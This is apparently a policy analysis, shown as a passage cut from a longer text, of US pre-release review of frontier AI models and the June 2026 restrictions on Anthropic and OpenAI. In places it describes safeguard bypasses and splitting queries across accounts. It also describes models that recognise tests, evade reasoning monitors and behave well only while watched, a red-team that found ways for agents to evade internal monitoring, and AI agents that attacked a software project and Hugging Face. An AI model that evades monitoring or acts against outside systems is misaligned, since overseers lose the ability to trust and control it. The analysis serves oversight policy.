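| Risk after safeguards | 10% chance of a useful answer per account | 33% | Refuse | Closing accounts after three attempts |
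| Benefit against harm | Benefits exceed expected harm | $2 billion against $100 million | Approve | An added yearly risk above 1 in 500 |

### Hazard levels

Officials can combine a capability limit with a check on safeguards by sorting models into levels and requiring stronger safeguards at each higher level. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper from November, proposes such a scale for the United States. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write it together and publish it within six months. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would check it against real incidents.

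The paper models its approach on the biosafety levels for laboratories and the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities. At the lowest biosafety level, people handle harmless microbes on an open bench. At the highest, for viruses such as Ebola, they wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through sealed cabinets. The Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities by the harm their material could do if nothing contained it. The equivalent for AI would be to test a model without safeguards to find its level, then test whether its safeguards are strong enough for that level.

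A scale also makes measurement errors near a boundary less serious. With several levels, a small error might add or remove one safeguard, whereas under a single limit it can make the difference between a ban and no restriction.

The comparison with nuclear material is limited, because a facility can weigh its plutonium, while a model's abilities depend on the tools and time it gets. The paper leaves the agencies to decide how many levels there should be and where to draw their boundaries, so most of the hard work remains. Six months is a short time for this work, given that AISI needed five months to build one cyber range. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, raises a similar problem with OpenAI's June proposal for a federal framework, which relies on severe-risk evaluations and audits whose methods don't yet exist.

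Developers already set their own capability or risk levels, though deciding whether the risk is acceptable is a separate step. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies and finds that they have capability thresholds, protection of the weights against theft, and deployment safeguards in common. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the capability levels at which a model would be dangerous without further measures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for the same four dangers as the EU's code of practice.

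The government scale would therefore look familiar to the companies, and the main change would be who controls it. At present a company writes its own levels, judges which one its model has reached, and can rewrite the policy if the result is inconvenient. Officials also can't assume that two companies' levels mean the same thing, and a cautious developer may lose customers to one with looser definitions.

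However, a company can revise its policy in weeks when a new kind of attack appears, and federal agencies rarely move that fast. Microsoft suggests that governments start from the practices companies have already developed but keep authority over the requirements. That seems sensible for the safeguards, where developers have the most experience. It is riskier for the levels, because every company would like its next model to fall just below a boundary.

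### Between approval and refusal

Rasser (2026) argued for more options in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, written a few weeks after the government's June restrictions. Some kind of conditional release will be better than either extreme for most models that stay on the developer's servers.

The simplest condition is a stronger safeguard. Officials could approve the invented biology model once the company starts closing accounts after three suspicious attempts. But an attacker who opened five accounts would get 15 attempts and a 26 percent chance of a useful answer, so the limit does little unless the company also knows who its customers are. Microsoft wants "know your customer" checks, like those in banking, that become stricter as the risk rises. Anthropic already does something similar by making biomedical organisations apply for Mythos while the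 public gets Fable. Such checks are hardest on legitimate users without an institution behind them, such as independent researchers in poor countries.

Monitoring can catch an attacker who passes the identity check, or one who uses a customer's stolen account. It works best when the company can see a pattern over many conversations. Someone who splits a dangerous question into ten harmless-looking ones and sends them to several companies may leave no pattern that any one company can see.

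Staged release lets a developer learn from a small group before offering the model to everyone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate controls for research, internal use and release to customers, with a review before the model moves to the next stage. A reviewer could add more stages after that, but small groups reveal only common problems. If one customer in 10,000 would find a way around the safeguards, a first stage with 1,000 customers has less than a 10 percent chance of including such a customer.

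Releasing a model only to trusted partners makes most sense when the model is good at hacking, because partners can use the head start to fix security holes. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", which may close once strong offensive abilities become widely available. Adding partners helps fix more holes but also creates more ways for the model to leak. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic began its limited release.

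Almost none of this works for open-weight models, because the developer no longer controls the copies or their safeguards. The reviewer of an open release should therefore rely on the results of tests without safeguards, which for the invented model means the 30 percent success rate. But the existing open model already succeeds 27 percent of the time, which would be a serious argument for allowing the release.

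### What a fair decision needs

The decision needs a written finding so that the developer can fix the problem or challenge a mistake. According to Rep. Trahan's office, each emergency order under the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have to state its basis, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. Once the developer met those conditions, the Commerce Secretary would have to withdraw the order. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before a provisional order, unless the danger was too imminent to allow it. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

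Parts of a finding may have to stay secret, so officials could give the full version to company staff who have security clearances and publish a summary. The US government doesn't publish the procedure for its current voluntary system, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

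A review deadline matters only if missing it has a consequence. If the developer may release the model once the deadline passes, an understaffed agency will let through models it hasn't examined. If the developer has to keep waiting, officials can block a model by doing nothing. A reasonable compromise would be to allow the release of hosted models, which the company can still withdraw, and delay the release of open weights a little longer.

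Someone other than the official who made the decision should hear the appeal, and quickly, since a ruling after 60 days comes too late for an order that expires after 45. Anthropic has proposed a draft bill that would involve a judge from the start. A judge in Washington could halt a model only for an imminent risk of harm on roughly the scale that the FRONTIER Act requires (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, 2026). A judge would be harder to pressure than a cabinet secretary. But few judges can assess a biology trial, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in limiting how often the government can halt models.

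Approvals should expire so that officials have to recheck the evidence, which may by then be out of date. A safeguard that held in March may fail in June because someone has published a way around it, even if the model hasn't changed.

### How results can mislead

If a model fails all 100 independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be about 3 percent. With a success rate of p, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − p)^100, which falls to 5 percent when p is 2.95 percent. A reviewer can therefore rule out only rates above 2.95 percent at 95 percent confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately the same limit. If the true rate were 2.95 percent, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

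To rule out a success rate of 1 in 1,000, testers would need to see the model fail about 3,000 times in a row. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest cyber range costs $168, so 3,000 runs would cost roughly $500,000. A government can afford this for a computer test, but a laboratory trial with 3,000 people is hardly practical.

The attempts also have to be independent. If ten testers each try a single approach ten times, the 100 failures may provide little more evidence than ten independent failures, which rule out only success rates above 26 percent.

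Testers may also underestimate what a model can do if they word their requests badly, give it too few tools or stop too early. If they had brought out only half of the invented model's ability, the trial would have shown a success rate of 15 percent, and the model would have passed because that is under the fixed limit of 25 percent. A low score therefore shows only what these testers got from the model, and attackers with more time may get more. Reviewers can reduce this error by using versions without safeguards and by giving testers at least the money and tools that a serious attacker would have, though some margin below the limit is still wise.

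A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model recognised when it was being tested. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that frontier models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning and can better control what the written reasoning shows. Reviewers have often checked written reasoning for signs that a model suspects a test, so they are losing one of their best checks.

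When AISI replayed the scenario in which a Claude model had acted against a real software project in July, newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output more often described the scenario as a test. Their conduct may have improved, or they may have attacked less because they treated the scenario as a test.

A model can hide a tendency to break rules more easily than it can hide a skill, because it only has to follow the rules during the test. Hiding a skill requires failing on purpose, and testers can train the model on similar tasks to bring the skill out. A good result on a test of conduct should therefore count for less in a release decision, unless reviewers can compare it with how the model behaves in real work.

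### Government testers and evaluators inside companies

Evaluators who work inside a company can see some of that real work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR would get much the same access as employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other groups that let it redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

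Reviewers with this depth of access can find problems that no test of a finished model would reveal. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents and found several ways for an agent to avoid it. They also found that at the start OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards (METR, October 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*).

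Government testers usually see much less of a company than evaluators working inside it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra on its cyber range. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) notes that risks now emerge earlier, during development. But government testers can use classified information, which is essential for assessing nuclear weapons risks, and their salaries don't depend on a developer's goodwill. Evaluators inside a company need its permission to be there. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies object that voluntary commitments reach only as far as companies allow, and want independent, mandatory audits.

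The November policy paper proposes combining the two by stationing federal examiners inside the leading developers. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, but could review only national security matters, not content moderation or business decisions. The paper compares them to the Pentagon staff who work inside weapons factories and to the examiners at large banks.

Bank supervisors can find problems and still fail to get them fixed in time. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve found that its own supervisors had noticed serious problems but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough. Examiners who spend years inside one company may also come to share its outlook, or hope to work there. Rotating them between companies would help, as would requiring officials to answer examiners' warnings in writing.

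A draft SAFE AI Act from two Democrats and a Republican in the House would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use, and would let the Commerce Secretary block a release, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a November revision of the FRONTIER Act would also require approval before release, but would rely on independent verification organisations for the testing. The revised FRONTIER Act no longer overrides stronger state laws. California's governor published *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), also in November, and the state's proposals include independent monitors inside laboratories and emergency shutdowns, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026).

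Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, the Secretary might have the power to stop a model but no examiners to advise on when to use that power.

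## The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI models in June 2026

On June 2, Trump signed an executive order that ruled out licensing. Officials had not yet finished the voluntary framework, so they used an export rule to force Anthropic to withdraw two frontier models and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of one of its own. Both companies had complied by the end of the month.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

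Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Like the later 5.2 versions, they were the same model, but Fable, the public version, had stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos only to trusted partners doing defensive security work. American and British officials had reviewed Fable before its release, according to CEPA, a foreign policy think tank.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which set off a 24-hour scramble, according to Rasser.

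The two sides disagree about the calls that followed. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave the company no details and that it never refused a fix (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

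At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Websites can usually guess which country a user is in, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

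In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that a narrow weakness did not justify recalling a commercial product, and that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also reported that every model it tried, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code. Sacks, by contrast, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable.

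Anthropic had an interest in playing the finding down, and the administration had an interest in defending its order. The two also had no agreed way to measure how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must do to use it, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would score very low on the first criterion.

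On June 26, Lutnick let selected partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again, but Fable stayed offline. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and customers could use Fable again the next day. Lutnick cited an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

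By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company had promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious bypasses, and computing power for official tests. Lutnick referred to such commitments in his letter lifting the controls, according to DW.

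Anthropic says CAISI examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, officials shut down a model whose safeguards were already very good, and could have learned this by asking CAISI first.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked it to limit the launch. A source told Axios that the request was made because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Unlike the restrictions on Anthropic, the request did not start with a reported flaw in the safeguards.

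On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies that the government had approved. OpenAI had expected that it might need to stagger the launch, but had not expected officials to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

OpenAI argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that its model was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks. In tests on two web browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete attack by itself. OpenAI also said this kind of government process should not become the default, because it kept good tools from defenders and other users. But it complied, calling the limited launch the best route to a wide release within weeks.

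CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On July 8, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission to release GPT-5.6 publicly. A White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. The denial seems to conflict with Axios' earlier report that Lutnick wanted to ensure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, 13 days after the limited launch (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)).

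### How a letter can impose a licence

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which American goods, software and technical information need an export licence. It usually does this through published rules, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that certain exports now need a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

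Under the "deemed export" rule, an engineer in California who gives controlled technical information to a Russian colleague in the same office is legally exporting it to Russia, even though nothing crosses a border. This rule allowed Lutnick to restrict foreigners inside the United States.

He relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that applies when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

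The main legal question is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user receives answers while the model stays on the developer's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

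The government could reply that remote access lets a foreign laboratory copy many of a model's abilities by distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* draws a close comparison with ordinary software, where giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that a computer runs is not a deemed export, even though engineers can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

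A different theory treats a model's answers as the controlled technology, since some of them could help build a cyber weapon. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered this at least arguable and the legal framework plausible. He wrote that the day before Bloomberg published the letter, which restricted the models themselves rather than particular answers. The worldwide scope is also difficult to defend, because a fear of Chinese and Russian military intelligence doesn't obviously justify cutting off a hospital in Canada.

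### Review by a court

The first lawsuit came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada. It sued on June 23 and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web (2026)). The Commerce Department withdrew the controls a week later, so the court had little left to cancel.

Export controls are harder to challenge in court than most government decisions because Congress exempted the Export Control Reform Act from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that people normally use to sue an agency. A company can still argue that officials exceeded the powers Congress gave them or violated the Constitution. The export rules also allow appeals to the under secretary who runs the bureau, but his boss, Lutnick, had signed this letter.

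Even a quick court ruling might have come too late to make much difference. When Anthropic sued in March over its separate dispute with the Pentagon, it won a temporary order after 17 days. At the same speed, a suit filed on June 12 would have brought relief on June 29, one day before the government lifted the controls.

### Other powers the government could have used

Sanctions law covers a wider range of dealings with foreigners than export law does, and the Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But Congress has barred the government from using sanctions law to block "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Defense Production Act, which Biden used to collect test results, would have been better suited to getting information than to stopping a release.

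Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish an export control for any model above a stated technical threshold. Developers would then know what the government was worried about, and the same rule would apply to all of them. The rule would take longer to write than a letter, though, and wouldn't settle whether remote access is an export.

### How fair and proportionate the restrictions were

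| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | The letter named a risk of use by foreign military intelligence, without evidence | The government published none |
| Published standard | None | None |
| Deadline | About 90 minutes for the company, none for the government | None for the government |
| Appeal | Inside the Commerce Department, or a difficult lawsuit | No formal order to appeal against |
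| Effect | Everyone lost two models already in use | Most customers waited 13 days for a new one |

On June 18, two Republican and two Democratic members of Congress asked Lutnick for much of the information missing from the table (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models could do the same things, what would end the restriction and who would decide, and whether he had followed the consultation steps in the 2018 Act. In July, the head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)).

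The administration's best argument for acting fast is that it could not know on June 12 how extensive the weakness in Fable's safeguards was. Someone had bypassed some of them within days of the model's release, and Anthropic expects that people will eventually find bypasses that unlock a wide range of attacks. The warning also came from a credible source, Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. Amazon therefore had a financial reason not to harm the company, though it also develops its own models. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a senior official told Politico the controls were "a last resort" after hours of pleading. Congress had not created an emergency power for AI models, so officials had to use existing law.

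This could justify suspending Fable for a few days while CAISI checked the report. It doesn't explain why the restriction lasted 18 days or why it included Mythos. The bypass concerned Fable's safeguards, while Mythos already had fewer and was available only to trusted partners. Some of those partners ran or defended critical infrastructure, and for two weeks they lost a tool for finding flaws.

The restriction on OpenAI was more proportionate. Nobody lost a product they were already using, some organisations got early access, and the delay was short. But OpenAI had even less protection than Anthropic, because a company can't easily challenge a request it has agreed to.

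### Licensing in practice

Critics with quite different politics concluded that the United States now had a licensing system, though no law had established one. The Center for American Progress, on the left, argues that the steps taken together amount to such a system, even though no single step created it. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, asks whether the government now has a kill switch for every flaw that anyone reports. Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) calls the result "essentially a licensing regime". In Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a longtime supporter of AI oversight criticizes the administration for choosing the "least answerable instrument it had".

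The argument depends on how Anthropic's case affected OpenAI's. After seeing Anthropic lose two products in an evening, OpenAI had good reason to treat a White House request as an order. Anthropic's case also showed that a voluntary review before release gives a developer no protection afterwards.

For 18 days, Anthropic needed a licence to offer Fable to foreigners, so "licensing" seems a fair description of the June order. "Informal pressure" better describes what OpenAI faced, though the White House can answer that OpenAI was already working with officials before the letter to Anthropic and might have agreed to a limited launch anyway. In some ways developers had less protection than under a real licensing law, which would normally set out what they had to prove and how to appeal. In September, both companies again complied when the White House asked them to keep new models from British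 testers. Still, the two June cases, which came before the voluntary framework was ready, are weak evidence of a permanent system.

### Was Anthropic singled out?

The June order followed a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. On February 27, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage military systems.

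On August 27, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that these actions were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than similar AI models. Days before the ban, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act, which would have treated the company as essential to national security.

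The ruling did not cover the June export controls on Anthropic's models. Several facts suggest that the controls were not simply revenge for the company's feud with the administration. They came from a different department and followed a specific report from outside the government. Two weeks later, the administration also restricted OpenAI, with which it had no comparable feud. Sacks denied any connection between the controls and the feud with Anthropic.

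But officials treated the two companies differently, sending OpenAI a request and Anthropic an order with penalties. The administration reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills, according to Rozenshtein. Hegseth publicly celebrated the action against Anthropic. The difference also has possible innocent explanations. Fable was already on sale when officials learned of the bypass, and if Sacks is right, Anthropic had turned down a chance to fix it.

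The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is correct. Written findings could have helped, especially if officials had run the same test on Fable and its competitors and published a summary. Rasser argues that the government needs a fair process whether or not anyone acted out of spite, because without one it has to take one technology company's word over another's. He proposes a permanent review agency with protections against industry influence and political pressure.

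Two of the four members who wrote to Lutnick introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, but it might not have prevented the June order. The act's limits apply only when the government's reason is an imminent catastrophic risk, and Lutnick's reason was that foreign military intelligence might get the models.

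## How much delay a review causes, and what the delay buys

Most of OpenAI's customers waited 13 days for GPT-5.6. The wait could be longer under Executive Order 14409, because officials can have a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it. The draft that Trump declined to sign on May 21 would have given officials up to 90 days.

### The proposed windows

Some AI companies had asked for 14 days, according to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks reportedly opposed the draft, while OpenAI supported it (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Trump cited the American lead over China as his reason for refusing, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models*. Politico called the cut to 30 days the industry's "latest victory" (quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order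 after delay*, 2026). Sean Cooksey of the lobbying firm BGR, formerly counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called it a minor win because the rest of the order had barely changed.

The cut from up to 90 days to 30 may also be smaller than it looks. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, based on a leaked copy, describes a period of up to 90 days before a model's "wider release". The signed order counts its 30 days back from the release to partners. If partners then have exclusive access for four weeks, the public gets the model 58 days after officials do.

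Senator Mark Warner's bills use two other periods, 21 days in S.5061 and 45 days in his later bill for an AI Safety Board.

US reviews of foreign investment offer a comparison because they also assess security risks and have legal deadlines. Under a 2018 law, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States has 45 days to review a deal and another 45 to investigate if it still has concerns. It can add 15 days in extraordinary circumstances, and the president then has 15 days to decide. A difficult case can thus take 120 days. In practice it can take longer, because the first 45 days begin only when the committee accepts the paperwork, and companies sometimes withdraw and refile to get more time. For simpler deals, companies can file a short declaration, which the committee must assess within 30 days.

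By that standard, even 90 days is not unusually long for a security review. But a company waiting for approval of a foreign investment can usually keep selling its products, while a frontier model loses value every week as rivals catch up. The comparison is more useful for showing that reviews can vary in length. Officials could clear most models within two or three weeks and take longer only when they can name a specific concern.

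### When a window delays release

A review delays release only if it finishes after everything else the developer has to do. Suppose a company needs 20 days for its own final tests and gives officials the model when those tests begin. A 14-day review then causes no delay, and a 30-day review causes a 10-day delay. If officials get the model only after the company has finished testing, the same reviews cause delays of 14 and 30 days.

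The government's voluntary framework makes it harder for the review to overlap with a company's own pre-release work. According to Axios, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. That makes the results more relevant to what the public will get, but leaves the company less of its own work to do during the review. Axios also reports that the model would be held in a high-security environment during the review, with limited employee access and detailed logs of who uses it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean limits on the company's own staff, who can't finish testing the model if they can't use it.

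As a compromise, developers could give officials an almost finished version for the slow tests of dangerous abilities, then a few days to check the safeguards on the final version.

### How much of the lead a review uses up

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* calculates from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3, 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) puts the gap in hacking skills at six to seven months. The table uses 91 and 198 days for these gaps.

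| Window | Delay if the company tests for 20 days at the same time | Full window as a share of the general lead | Full window as a share of the cyber lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (some companies) | None | 15% | 7% |
| 21 days (S.5061) | 1 day | 23% | 11% |
| 30 days (signed order) | 10 days | 33% | 15% |
| 45 days (AI Safety Board bill) | 25 days | 49% | 23% |
| 90 days (May draft) | 70 days | 99% | 45% |

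These shares overstate the loss if developers keep working during the review. Suppose an American developer finishes a new model every four months, and a Chinese developer matches each one three months later. If a review delays every release by a month while work on the next model continues, customers get each American model a month late, and the American developer's public lead stays at two months. If all development stopped during each review, the American developer would fall another month behind schedule with each model and lose its lead after three models.

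The loss would be smaller still if the Chinese laboratory relied on distillation, because it could not start copying the American model's answers until the release. Raschka's three months may already include some review delay, since the comparison came four months after officials finished the voluntary framework.

Limiting employees' access to a new model slows development, because AI companies use their newest models to build the next ones. If a new model makes researchers 10 percent faster, keeping them from using it for 30 days loses about three days of progress. Unlike the delay from a late release, these losses accumulate from one model to the next.

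### What the delay costs

A review also delays the model's benefits to the public. The invented biology model described earlier was worth $2 billion a year, so a 30-day delay would cost about $164 million and a 90-day delay about $493 million. The same example put the damage from a biological attack at $1 trillion. On those figures, a 30-day review is worth the delay if it cuts the chance of such an attack by at least 1 in 6,000. Extending the review to 90 days is worth it only if the extra time cuts that chance by at least a further 1 in 3,000. This is harder to justify because reviewers would probably run their most informative tests first.

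While a release is delayed, a developer loses less than its total revenue, because customers can keep paying for the old model. If a company with $5 billion in yearly revenue expects a new model to increase that by 10 percent, each day of delay costs it about $1.4 million, or $41 million over 30 days. The loss could be larger if a rival released a better model in the meantime and customers switched.

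Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that businesses that build on these models face delays they can't control. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* advises them to settle in their contracts who bears the cost of a late release. It also notes that the order doesn't specify what happens if a review finds a security problem. Customers can plan more easily for a definite 30-day delay than for a possible one.

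Smaller developers have fewer older products to sell while they wait. A start-up with six months of cash spends a sixth of it during a 30-day delay. Many companies with less advanced models will probably fall outside the current framework, which spares them the delay and might help them catch up. But some worry that customers will prefer models that look government-approved, according to Nolan. Companies that work with open weights aren't sure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

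In an article on the website of the advocacy group Encode, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology points out that many of the most worrying risks come from how developers use models internally. A barrier to release does nothing about those risks, and it lengthens the period when a company has a powerful model that independent experts can't examine. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during such a period. Toner's objection is strong against a rule that only postpones release, but weaker if officials and outside testers use the time to examine the model and someone also checks how the company uses it internally.

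### Competition with China

RANE, a risk intelligence company, argues that the June restrictions on American models threatened to slow innovation and help Chinese rivals develop models and sell them abroad. A review slows development mainly if it keeps researchers from using their models or reduces the money available for new ones. Foreign sales depend on what customers can buy today and whether they expect to keep access to it.

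After a 30-day delay, a hospital in Brazil choosing between an American model and a free Chinese one would still find the American model about two months ahead. After a 90-day delay, the two would have almost the same general ability, and the hospital might reasonably choose the free one. The hospital might also worry more about a sudden withdrawal, like the 18-day shutdown of Fable, than about a predictable wait before release. The case against a 90-day delay is therefore fairly strong, but the lead over China is a weak reason to reject a delay of 14 or 30 days, especially if the review overlaps with the company's own tests.

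Some opponents of compulsory review accept a short wait. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026), a James Madison Institute article against compulsory powers, endorses Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier's proposal that developers show CAISI any model with materially new abilities a few weeks before its release. The window in the signed order is about as long, so the disagreement is mainly about whether officials can block a release.

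### Whether defenders can use the time

For critical infrastructure, the main benefit of delay is time to repair weaknesses before attackers get the same tools. But the order's 30 days come before trusted partners receive the model, so a full-length review also delays the defenders. If attackers will have an equally capable open-weight model in six and a half months, partners who wait 30 days lose 15 percent of their time to prepare. Toner thought it would have been better if CISA had received Mythos early and coordinated defences with infrastructure operators. Because 30 days is a maximum, officials could give some partners access after a week without changing the order.

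Anthropic gave Mythos to roughly 50 organisations in April and expanded access to about 200 on June 2, according to A&O Shearman's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). The first group had about two months before Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, while the about 150 organisations added in June had a week. Fable's safeguards gave them some further protection, but a week is very little time for a hospital or water utility to make repairs.

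AI has found flaws much faster than maintainers have fixed them. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, and 4,866 more that had been reported to the software's maintainers, a repair rate of about 4 percent (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). If the count goes back to April, maintainers fixed roughly one flaw a day, so another 30 days would have added about 30 repairs. The true repair rate may be higher, because many of the reports were probably recent and some fixes may not have been recorded in the ledger. A few repairs to widely used software could also matter more than thousands of others.

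Still, a longer window will achieve little if nobody has time to write and install the repairs. The clearinghouse under the White House order is supposed to confirm flaws and rank them for repair, which should help maintainers who get more reports than they can read. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the June draft of the House bill went further and would have had CISA pay American developers of critical open-source software to fix and maintain it. It would also have made AI companies give those developers access to models that can find and repair flaws.

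For risks involving weapons of mass destruction, the delay mainly gives developers time to strengthen safeguards. Anthropic's new filter for Fable took less than three weeks, which suggests that 30 days can be enough to fix a known weakness in a hosted model. Because open-weight models are exempt, the government loses the chance to stop a release that nobody can undo. According to Axios, the framework also explicitly avoids restricting these models after release.

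A completed review might also increase trust. TechTarget suggests customers may have more confidence in a developer that takes part, though others may dislike the government's involvement. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted in the same article as Toner, warns that testing could create a false sense of security because laboratory tests can't cover all the ways people will use a general-purpose model. He still supports voluntary testing because officials may know things about foreign attackers that a company doesn't.

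### Foreign open-weight models

Critics often object that the review covers American companies while anyone can download a Chinese model. Nolan notes that the framework leaves out the releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that worry Washington most. An attacker who can't get past the safeguards on an American model could wait a few months for an open one with similar capabilities.

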